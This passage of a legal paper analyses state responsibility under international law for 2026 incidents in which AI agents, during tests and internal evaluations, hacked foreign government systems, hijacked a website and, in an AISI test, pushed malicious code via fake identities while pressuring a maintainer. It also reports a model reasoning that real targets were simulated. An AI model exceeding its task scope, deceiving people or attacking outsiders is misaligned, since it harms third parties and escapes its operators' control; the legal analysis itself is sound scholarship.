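
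### The standard of care for a state's own system

Other obligations require only proper care. A government running its own system has fewer excuses for failing to take that care than a host state supervising a company, because it chooses the system's task, settings and internet access, and can normally stop the run.

Boutin argues that a state's duty to make its military AI comply with international law includes testing, auditing and monitoring the system. A government that buys a system must seek information from the supplier and test the product itself. Complexity, commercial secrecy and wilful blindness do not excuse a failure to do so. If tests show that a system cannot comply with the law, the state should stop developing it or restore enough human involvement.

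These duties come mainly from the law of war and human rights law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. No comparable treaty requires a health ministry to review an agent that looks up statistics. An injured state would have to argue that a careful government would take similar steps anyway. That argument is plausible for an agent with known hacking ability, but less plausible for a chatbot that drafts letters.

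The plea of reasonable mistake also depends on whether the state took care. In the second version of Pacholska's example, nobody verified the target although someone could have, so the state cannot rely on the plea. A ministry would face the same problem if it let an agent act on outside systems without human approval when requiring approval was practical.

Boutin also considers whether military AI is so unpredictable that states should be strictly liable for it, and concludes that strict liability would require new rules.

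### Force majeure

A state that lost control of an AI system might plead force majeure. Article 23 of the International Law Commission's Articles excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to perform its obligation. The excuse does not apply if performance only became more difficult, if the event was of an easily foreseeable kind, if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, or if the state had assumed the risk. The Commission added that neglect rules it out even where the injury itself was accidental.

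A government that gives a capable agent a hard task and an open internet connection has usually created the situation itself. But the Commission allowed a little leeway for a state that contributed to the event unwittingly and in good faith, by doing something it would do differently in hindsight. This might benefit the first government that encounters a new kind of failure.

On 7 September 2026 the UK's minister for AI told Parliament that AI agents had, in several recent cases, taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). After that statement, it would be much harder for the British government to call another such case unforeseen.

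Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon as force majeure, which excuses the state, while a design failure that the state overlooked may make it responsible. A faulty chip that corrupts a command would count as a mechanical malfunction. An agent that completes its task in a way nobody wanted has not malfunctioned in that sense, and Pacholska warns against treating every malfunction of military AI as a technical error. The state would have a stronger claim to force majeure if hackers seized a well-protected government system and used it against a third country, though it might then also deny that the act was its own.

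Even if the plea succeeds, the state might still have to compensate for material loss, because the ILC Articles leave that question open.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven AI models on a cybersecurity challenge set in simulated networks. To measure their full capabilities, it had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

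In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It stressed that no model had broken out of its secure environment, since the internet connection was intentional, but the agents had gone beyond the scope of the test.

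AISI is a state organ under Article 4 because it is a directorate of a government department. It describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still placed it there on 6 August. The government page for *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech of 12 October, names a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so ministers may have reorganised the department since. AISI would be a state organ as a directorate of either department.

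**Attribution** is fairly easy because civil servants doing their official work chose the task, the models and the open connection. They never told an agent to attack anyone, but under Article 7 a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions.

The United Kingdom's best argument is that how the agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone", as Narayan said of the summer's incidents in a statement to Parliament. This explains why nobody expected the attack, but on Boutin's view the conduct that matters is the decision to run the agent. Lee's concern for an unknowing owner hardly applies either, because the institute ran the test to find out what dangerous things the models could do.

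Some of the human conduct was very direct. AISI reports that nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet against outsiders or not to deceive people. In a number of runs, staff had also misconfigured the task, so that the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. (This does not explain everything, because the agent sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.)

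Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 but did not run the test, so its part in the incident was private conduct.

**Breach** is much harder to establish. If the maintainer lives in the Netherlands, there was no violation of sovereignty on the usual Western reading, because a private software project is not an inherently governmental function and the maintainer rejected the code, so no system there stopped working. On the British reading, there is no separate rule of sovereignty to violate.

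The French position comes closer, because it requires only unauthorised access. But opening accounts on a public website and submitting code for review is not obviously access to anyone's system, even though GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. One member of the public opened the suspicious code, in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The ILC Articles contain no general rule against attempts, so an injured state could not simply argue that the attack would have been wrongful if it had worked.

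If responsibility depended on whether AISI took enough care, its own admissions would help the other side. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgment about open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, which suggests that they were feasible in this one. In its favour, the configuration was common practice among evaluators, and the extent and severity of the behaviour surprised AISI. A court could well find the precautions inadequate, though it would have to avoid judging them with hindsight. A force majeure defence would almost certainly fail, because AISI chose the conditions and could disconnect the agents at any time.

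The evidence about what the model knew is conflicting. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put the model through simulated replicas of the test. It frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

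Under current law, this does not count as knowledge on the part of the United Kingdom, because only what the institute's staff knew could count, and they learned of the attack on 28 July. The findings matter more for later tests. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. A government that dismissed such behaviour would find it harder to call the next incident a reasonable mistake.

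The UK AISI cybertesting incident caused little harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concluded that it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that "impacted real people and organizations". The two statements are compatible, because having to deal with fake accounts affects a maintainer, but a state would be unlikely to present a claim over it.

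The absence of harm matters mainly because, on the usual Western reading of sovereignty, the claim then fails before anyone discusses compensation.

AISI did much of what an injured state might have asked for anyway. It published what had happened, notified GitHub, helped to remove what the agent had left behind and contacted other affected parties. But it concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". If the code had gone into software that a Dutch hospital used, and the hospital's systems had then failed, the United Kingdom would very probably be responsible, because the attribution would be the same and the damage would satisfy the usual test.

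In this incident, a state organ was running the model and the target was private, which is nearly the reverse of the Medicare intrusion.

### Companies that work for governments

Governments get most of their AI from companies. On the facts known by December 2026, a government's own use or testing of a company's model clearly meets a test of attribution. Most other ties between governments and AI companies do not, though American proposals for private cyber operations would meet or nearly meet one, depending on their form.

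**Defence contracts** are the most visible of these ties. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Soldiers' use of a model under such a contract is an act of the United States, whoever built the model. The company's own research and testing remain private conduct, even if the contract pays for some of them. If the company's engineers ran the model during a military operation under an officer's direction, that work would fall under Article 8.

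These contracts also do not make the companies so dependent on the state that they become de facto state organs. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused the department's demand that it drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As in the Bosnian Genocide case, open disagreement like this is evidence of real independence.

Whether **testing before release** is an act of the state depends on who runs the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute, is part of the Commerce Department, so the tests it runs are acts of the United States. A company that tests a model in its own laboratory and sends the results to the government is acting for itself.

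If officials design a test and the company runs it, attribution depends on what the officials told the company to do, as it does when a government orders a system. A government that has tested a model is not responsible for everything customers later do with it, but it would have trouble denying that it knew what the model could do.

**State-backed laboratories in China** include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government backs. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a private hedge fund. If Chinese law made a laboratory part of a city government, all its official work, including pure research, would be an act of China. If the laboratory were a separate institution, Article 5 would not normally apply, because training models is not an exercise of governmental authority, and an injured state would have to rely on Article 8. On the known facts, DeepSeek does not meet any of these tests.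 The Shanghai laboratory's conduct is more plausibly attributable to China, but that depends more on the laboratory's legal status and how it is run than on its funding.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, which gives officials a power to demand help. An injured state would still need evidence that officials had used that power, although some people regard every Chinese company as an arm of the state because of the law. Similarly, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models, which showed that officials could direct the company on one matter but did not make its other conduct attributable to the United States.

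**American plans to enlist companies in cyber operations** come closest to making private conduct attributable to the state. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. These incentives are probably not enough to make a company's attacks attributable to the United States, because the company still decides whether and whom to attack, much as the contras decided how to use American money.

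A bill that US Representative David Schweikert introduced in 2025 would let the president issue letters of marque against cybercriminals. These commissions once authorized private ships to attack enemy vessels. A company holding one would be exercising governmental power conferred by law, so Article 5 would almost certainly apply. If the company's AI agent attacked the wrong servers and disabled a hospital in a friendly country, the United States would also be responsible for that under Article 7.

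The government could instead hire a company, without such a commission, to disable one criminal group's servers. The operation it ordered would be attributable to the United States under Article 8. The agent's detour to the hospital would be attributable only if it was incidental to that operation or if officials had effective control of the operation. The United States could therefore be responsible for the mistake under a letter of marque but not under a contract.

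## 2026: intrusions by private companies' AI systems in other countries

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, while the companies were running them for their own purposes. At least two of these incidents crossed a border. OpenAI's agents took over a website in Germany and got into several government services in Australia. Unlike in the UK institute's test, no government was running the models, so a claim against the United States would have to start from what a private company did.

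### The incidents and when people learned of them

In spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. The public heard about it only in early September, from a Reuters report that van Benthem describes on EJIL: Talk!. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found signs that OpenAI agents tried to hack into websites as early as 6 March and perhaps as recently as 16 September.

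In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, which makes tools for AI developers. Hugging Face is an American firm, so this was mainly a domestic matter, but governments learned from it what such agents could do. The incident also led OpenAI to review its training records, and in doing so it found the Australian intrusions, Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

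Anthropic acknowledged that an early version of its model Claude had hacked three companies during training, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident. Some attacks Anthropic found in August had continued for hours after its own logs showed the target was outside the task, as Alpert notes for the Lowy Institute. Google's models hacked other companies in May. Google found out in July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the hacks in September, according to Hashim. Such break-ins raise a question of state responsibility only if the victim or its computers were in another country.

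The Australian case is the best documented. The model entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra). It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government the model could make the server carry out its instructions. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

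OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. The files it took held aggregated statistics that have since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

Medicare was one of several targets. In late September, OpenAI named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). By 6 October, the company had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state government websites and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth Australian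 government site. The government systems named in these accounts are all Australian.

News of the Medicare intrusion travelled slowly:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and apparently did not mention it.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public.
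- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability and told Australia's national cyber security centre.
- On 19 September, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office found out.
- On 24 September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public.

None of these published timelines includes the date American officials learned of the intrusion. OpenAI said it discovered the incident in August, so the officials are very unlikely to have known before then.

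### Whether the intrusion was an act of the United States

Australia could not attribute the intrusion to the United States under any of the rules.

OpenAI is not a state organ under Article 4 of the ILC Articles. American law does not make it part of the government, and because it has customers and investors, it is far from completely dependent on the state. Its contract with the Defense Department does not change this, because an internal evaluation is not work done for the department.

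Article 5 would apply only if American law had given OpenAI governmental powers and the company had been using them at the time. Looking up another country's medicine spending is ordinary research, so this run would not have involved such powers even if OpenAI had held them for some other task. Article 7, which covers organs and bodies that exceed their authority, therefore does not help Australia either.

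Article 8 looks more promising because someone gave the model its task, but by Albanese's account that was OpenAI's research team. An OpenAI spokesperson described the runs as "an internal evaluation" in which the models "took actions we did not intend", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). Nobody has produced evidence that an American official asked for the research, chose the target or supervised the run. Australia would also fail under the looser overall control test, which would require it to show that the US government helped plan what OpenAI's models did in evaluations.

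Article 11 applies only if the United States has clearly adopted the intrusion as its own, and it has not. The White House has promoted American AI to allies as "trusted technology", as Alpert points out, but general praise for an industry does not amount to adopting a particular intrusion. Article 16 does not apply because no other state committed a wrongful act that the United States could have assisted.

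Alpert also observes that if a Russian or Chinese entity had done the same, Australia would rightly have assumed a deliberate political choice. That assumption may be sensible for an intelligence agency deciding what to worry about, but in law the company's nationality does not replace evidence of instructions or control. The International Court of Justice refused to find that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay mines, although the suspicion was far from absurd. A claim against China over a Chinese laboratory's model would need the same kind of proof as a claim against the United States over OpenAI's.

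Van Benthem writes that the 2026 incidents have so far involved relations among companies, or between companies and governments, and might involve relations between states in the future. That is true of attributing the intrusions to a state, but a private intrusion can already raise an issue between two states if the host state should have prevented it.

### What American officials knew on 18 June

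To win that claim, Australia would first have to persuade a court that the duty to prevent covers harm done through computer networks, which the United States doubts.

The order of events would then weaken its case. On 18 June the Hugging Face intrusion had not yet happened, and Google had not discovered its models' break-ins. The incident involving the German website had probably already happened, but the public did not know about it. OpenAI itself had not noticed the Medicare intrusion. Albania had lookouts watching the channel where the mines lay, but American officials had no comparable view of one model's internet traffic during an internal evaluation. The claim almost certainly fails under the narrow version of the duty, which covers only operations that a state knows or should know about.

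Australia's case would be stronger if OpenAI had noticed the German takeover in spring and told the US government. Officials would then have known that the company's agents had already interfered with a foreign website, and could much more easily have foreseen a second intrusion a few weeks later. Any such message would be among the first evidence Australia would want to see.

Otherwise, Australia would have to rely on the general danger. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* states that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now", which Australia could cite to show that governments had reason to act early. But the review also says that even the companies developing the technology do not know the full extent of the risks. The United States would surely quote that to argue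 that its officials could not have known more than the companies did.

The United States has the stronger argument about June. "Months ago" is vague, and a warning that models might one day act this way is very different from knowledge that a particular company's models were doing so. The knowledge standard in the International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities would suit Australia better, but the articles require physical consequences, which reading statistics does not have.

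### American rules and testing in June 2026

Even if the general danger was enough to require precautions, Australia would have to show that the American ones were inadequate.

Hacking was already a US federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. But the Act's main offences require a person to access a computer intentionally, so they are hard to apply when a model breaks in and nobody at the company meant it to.

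California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had more specific rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and the model in the Medicare intrusion was an internal one. But the law defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the intrusion under it, even after finding it.

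California's law counts as part of the American effort, and so do its limits, because a federal state is responsible for what its constituent units do and can also take credit for it.

At the federal level, an agreement with OpenAI had since 2024 given the Commerce Department's testing body access to major new models before and after their release. Officials can learn a lot about what models can do from such testing, but a test timed around a product launch might easily have missed the model that entered the Medicare portal, which was unreleased and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. To prevent this intrusion, a rule would have had to cover what companies do with models inside their own laboratories.

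Australia could also cite a 2023 US executive order that required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A state may change its policies, but the United States would struggle to argue that it never had the means to demand such information. Even if that argument succeeded, weak legal powers are no excuse under the Alabama ruling.

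The United States would reply that Australia had no better rules of its own. It was only after the intrusion that Australia's review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to ABC News, it was still unclear in November whether the intrusion had broken any Australian law. Australia had no reporting rule in June, which makes it awkward for Australia to claim that every careful government would have had one by then.

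This reply has some merit, but the two countries were not in the same position. The care required of a state depends on the danger that activities on its territory pose to others, and the United States hosts many of the leading AI companies. Similarly, a country without a nuclear power station can tell its neighbour to inspect its reactors properly, even though it carries out no such inspections itself.

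A court could reasonably find the American precautions weak. It would be harder to find that they fell below a standard that states recognised in June 2026, because there was hardly any state practice to derive one from. Australia would also have to identify which precaution was missing. A good candidate would be a requirement to monitor internal models with internet access in real time, since someone watching might have stopped the run. A duty to report test results to the government seems much less likely to have made a difference.

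### Whether the harm was serious enough

The small amount of harm is probably the biggest obstacle for Australia, because better evidence about American officials would not remove it.

Many of the states that accept a duty to prevent cyber harm apply it only where there are serious adverse consequences. Australian ministers' statements suggest that OpenAI's Medicare breach had none. On 24 September, Marles told reporters that "the system itself has not been in any way compromised" and described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In November, Albanese also called the direct implications minor, though he added that an incident elsewhere might have more serious ones (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). These statements were meant to reassure the public,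 but American lawyers would quote them to argue that the harm was not serious enough for the duty to apply.

Australia could reply that the model went a little further than reading, because it wrote a file to a government server. Albanese said that investigators were looking into this, but a small test file does not stop a server from working. Australia could also emphasise that the model had been able to make the server carry out instructions, and so might have done real damage. That ability shows how dangerous the vulnerability was, but it does not amount to harm.

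Australia would have a better argument if it counted the intrusions together. If one company's models entered five or six government sites, Australia could say the episode as a whole was serious even if no single intrusion was. The repetition would also be good evidence of poor safeguards. Still, several small intrusions into statistics sites have less effect than one hospital losing its computers.

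Australia might also claim what it spent on the investigation and repairs, much as Canada claimed the cost of collecting pieces of Cosmos 954. But Canada was collecting radioactive debris, and it relied on a treaty that made the Soviet Union liable. If the intrusion itself was not serious enough to breach the duty, the high cost of investigating it would probably not change that.

On the French and African view, by contrast, any unauthorised access by a state violates sovereignty. A court that took this view, and did not separately require serious consequences, could treat the intrusion as the kind of act the United States had to try to prevent. Australia would still have to prove that the United States had not taken enough care.

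### Who had to warn Australia

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after its security team recorded the intrusion before emailing Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might not have discovered the intrusion without the email.

OpenAI's silence does not automatically mean that the United States breached international law. The duty to warn in Corfu Channel applied to a government that knew of the danger, and OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the government's. The United States had a duty to warn Australia only if its officials knew of the intrusion, or perhaps if they should have known.

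If OpenAI told an American agency in August and the agency did not pass the warning on, Australia would have a real complaint. The agency could not easily defend its silence by saying it was still checking the details. Kwon told the committee that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Albania only needed to tell the British ships that there were mines ahead, even if it did not yet know who had laid them.

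If nobody told the government, Australia would have to argue that the government failed by not having a reporting rule. The argument is coherent, and the Australian review supports part of it by noting that developers have the best view of how their models behave. A government that does not require them to share what they see has chosen to depend on their goodwill. But for the reasons given above, Australia would find it hard to show that international law already required a reporting rule.

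An earlier warning would have let Services Australia repair the portal about a month sooner, but it could not have undone the June intrusion. Nobody has shown that anyone else used the vulnerability in the meantime, so the delay may have caused no additional harm. The United States could also point out that the news then took nine days to get from an Australian inbox to the prime minister's office. That does not excuse any earlier delay by OpenAI or Washington, but it makes it harder to argue that a warning a few days earlier would have changed much.

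### The same intrusion after the July disclosures

Now suppose that everything happened in the same way, but on 18 August.

By then American officials would have known that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The risk was based on a real incident rather than a theory about what advanced models might do, and OpenAI was still training and evaluating models. If a court applied the approach of the 2007 genocide judgment to AI, the United States would have had enough notice to do something about OpenAI. Ireland's position on identifiable risks supports the same conclusion. On the narrowest view, Australia would still need to show that the United States knew about the intrusion into Australia's own portal.

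In about a month, officials could have asked OpenAI which internal models still had internet access and who was watching them. They could also have asked the company to disconnect those models or monitor them live until it understood what had gone wrong, and to report any foreign victim immediately. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time, and OpenAI could not have finished checking its old records. By early October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to review about 50 petabytes of data.

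The United States might reply that it reasonably relied on OpenAI to deal with the problem. The company eventually introduced extra monitoring during training and promised immediate notification. Relying on a company can be part of due diligence if officials check what it is doing. It would be less reasonable to rely on a company that had strong commercial reasons to continue its research and had not told the government about its other incidents.

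By mid-September the American position would be even weaker, because the public then knew about the German website, Anthropic had reported four incidents, and the British government had told Parliament that agents were exceeding their operators' intentions.

This example may not be entirely hypothetical, because Transluce's evidence suggests that on 16 September OpenAI agents might still have been exploiting web security services to get around restrictions. If any of them entered another government's system after July, that government would have a stronger claim on the question of knowledge than Australia has in the Medicare case.

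However, the later date does not change how serious the harm was. If the model took the same statistics in August, a court that required serious consequences would still reject the claim. But if an intrusion disabled a hospital, the later date could decide the case.

### Officials who learn of the intrusion and do nothing

In another version, the intrusion happens on 18 June, but an OpenAI engineer sees it start and calls an official at the Commerce Department. The official notes the call but does nothing further, and the run continues for three hours.

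Knowledge is now easy to prove. The official has about as much time as the Albanian authorities had after their lookouts reported the British ships, and could call the company back to ask it to stop the run, and alert Canberra. Neither step is expensive or requires new legal powers. The failure to take them is an omission by a state organ, so it is easy to attribute to the United States.

The United States said in 2021 that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified, which would also help Australia. American lawyers might reply that this statement concerned notices from other governments, but it would be odd for a government to owe less when the company running the model has called to report the intrusion in progress.

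If the run had ended within minutes, the official might have had no chance to stop it. The official would still have failed to give a needed warning, because the portal would still be vulnerable the next morning. Austria expressly says that a state must at least inform the injured state. A government that limits its duty to stopping activity already under way would probably disagree that it had to warn the injured state once the run was over.

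Even here, the break-in itself would remain OpenAI's private act, because a state does not adopt conduct merely by tolerating it. Australia could rely on Article 11 or Article 8 only if the official did more, such as calling back to ask OpenAI to keep the model running.

The harm requirement leads to a rather unattractive result in this version. On the usual Western view, American officials could knowingly let an American model take an ally's files without breaching any duty to prevent it, because the files were not important enough. A court would probably be tempted to find the consequences serious, or to adopt the stricter French view of sovereignty. Governments that want to avoid this result could accept a separate duty to warn another state of any known intrusion into its systems, however small, which would usually take one phone call.

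### How governments responded

Australia directed its complaints and threats at OpenAI. On 24 September, Albanese told Altman of the country's "extreme concern", announced a taskforce and referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI. Marles said the taskforce would examine whether the intrusion was illegal and whether existing laws were fit for purpose.

Altman declined to appear before the committee on 6 October, and Kwon went in his place. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. It also said that it would welcome a reporting regime.

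On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists obligations that companies might face, including maintaining security controls during development as well as after release, notifying the government rapidly of incidents, and letting outsiders evaluate their models. The government will also explore legal protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, since companies may otherwise hide them.

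The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare intrusion, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

These reforms would make it easier to judge other governments' diligence. If Australia requires live security controls on internal models and other countries copy it, a host state without such rules will find it harder to call them impractical. But the new standard would apply to later incidents, so a court should not use a law Australia plans to pass in 2027 to decide what the United States should have done in June 2026.

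**Germany** has a stronger legal basis for a complaint than Australia. It accepts that the duty to prevent is binding in cyberspace, and it uses the Corfu Channel wording, so it would not have to show that a state was behind the agents. If the hijacking stopped the website from working for its owner, that might also be treated as more serious harm than the copying of Australia's statistics. But Germany would find it even harder to show American knowledge, because the takeover came before almost all the other incidents. Germany does not appear to have publicly accused the United States.

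**The United States** has not publicly accepted legal responsibility for the intrusions. President Trump said in September that he would form an "AI Force", but continued to call fears about AI a "hoax", according to an ABC News headline. The remark could be slightly useful to an injured state in a later case, because it suggests that he knew of the alleged danger. More than 20 countries, including Australia, have called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. The United States and China have not joined them, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Their refusal does not breach any obligation, because the call is only a political statement.

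**Britain** wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the government would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

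The part on disclosure could matter most for intrusions like the one in Australia. If host governments promised to require reports from their companies and pass those reports on to affected states, Australia would not have to depend on a company emailing the right address. A promise only to encourage companies to be open would add very little.

The compact's legal form would also matter. A treaty could create the primary rule that injured states currently have trouble finding. A political declaration would not be binding, but courts could still use it as evidence of what careful governments do. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, a useful agreement there would cover the countries with the largest AI companies, although their membership also makes a vague agreement more likely.

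### Why no state has accused the United States

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have publicly alleged that the United States was responsible under international law for any of these intrusions. American lawyers could argue that this silence shows that states do not believe they have a duty to prevent such intrusions.

In its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary international law, the International Law Commission accepted that a failure to react over time can show that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A few months of silence about aggregated health statistics hardly meets those conditions, so it is weak evidence of acceptance.

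Australia also had many reasons not to accuse an ally. The harm was small, there was no evidence about American officials, and Australia's legal position is only that states "should" act against cyber operations they know about. Australia could get an apology, information and promises directly from OpenAI. According to Pearlman, Australia also wants American AI companies to invest in research and development there.

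The last of these reasons has legal consequences. The PM&C review recommends that Australia encourage frontier AI companies to set up research and training there, partly to gain leverage over them. If they come, Australia will become a host state. Any strict duty it asserted against the United States today could then be used against Australia if a model trained in Sydney got into an Indonesian government server. A government in that position might prefer not to define the duty too precisely, even if it believes one exists.

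No government has publicly accepted that a host state has no obligations in such cases. Australia called the intrusion unacceptable, and the countries that regard the duty to prevent harm as binding have not withdrawn their positions. Their silence leaves the law roughly as it was before the summer.

That could change if governments stay silent. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. It would become more plausible that states see these intrusions as a matter for domestic law if, over the next few years, dozens of governments learned of serious damage from foreign companies' models, had good evidence that the host governments were careless, and complained only to the companies. The lack of formal claims after Chernobyl still weakens arguments for strict liability forty years later. A government that wants to be able to bring a claim later could say now, without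 accusing anyone, that it considers host states bound to take reasonable care.

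## What the injured state may claim and do

An injured state must choose what to accuse the host state of, because the accusation determines what it can claim. In the earlier example, a model escapes from a company in state A, copies itself to rented servers in B and C, and disables a hospital network in D. If the model's conduct is attributable to A, A is legally responsible for the attack itself and must end it and make good the harm. If A is responsible only for failing to take a precaution against the escape, D must show what that precaution would have changed in order to get compensation, and D has almost no case for using force.

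If A is responsible on neither basis, D can still take measures against it that are unfriendly but lawful.

### Stopping the harm and preventing another

Under Article 30 of the ILC Articles, a responsible state must stop an ongoing wrongful act. Wrongful acts include omissions, so if C has a duty to prevent such harm and leaves the attacking server connected, it must have the server disconnected.

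The duty to stop does not depend on how burdensome stopping would be. If C's own officials were running the model unlawfully, they would have to end the attack even if that ruined an expensive project. The burden matters more when the source is a private customer's server, because C's underlying duty is then only to take reasonable measures. C could argue that it need not switch off a whole data centre to stop one copy.

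The Medicare intrusion had already ended when Australia heard of it, so there was nothing left to stop. But Article 30 also requires a responsible state to offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". An assurance is normally a promise, while a guarantee is a practical step, such as a new inspection rule.

In the LaGrand case, the United States had failed to tell German prisoners that they could contact their consulate. Germany wanted assurances that this would not happen again, and the International Court of Justice held that the American commitment to a programme of improvements was enough. A court might similarly accept an American commitment to supervise internal testing, but it probably would not write the rules itself. The Trail Smelter arbitrators did impose detailed controls, but the two governments had asked them to.

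### Reparation

Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury that the wrongful act caused. In the Chorzów Factory case of 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state must undo the effects of its wrongful act as completely as it can. Article 34 lists three forms of reparation, which a state may have to combine.

**Restitution**, under Article 35, means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. The host state might have to ensure that the hospital regains control of its accounts and that the company deletes the files it copied. It does not have to do what is materially impossible, or what would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. This could lead to a dispute if the company had already trained a new model on the files. D might demand that the new model be destroyed, and the host state would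 reply that money was a fairer remedy.

**Compensation**, under Article 36, covers damage that can be measured in money, including proven loss of profits. For the hospital, this would include the cost of new computers, extra staff and moving patients elsewhere.

**Satisfaction**, under Article 37, covers injury that restitution and compensation cannot make good. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. If Australia ever established a US breach over the Medicare intrusion, satisfaction would probably be its main remedy. OpenAI's apology would not count as an apology from the United States, because the company does not speak for the country.

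Injury includes moral as well as material damage. The Commission's examples of moral damage include pain, the loss of loved ones and the affront of an intrusion on someone's private life. Reading patient records fits the last example better than it fits any category of property damage. States can suffer moral damage too. In the 1990 Rainbow Warrior arbitration, the tribunal found that France had harmed New Zealand's dignity and prestige by breaking an agreement about two French agents who had helped sink a ship in Auckland.

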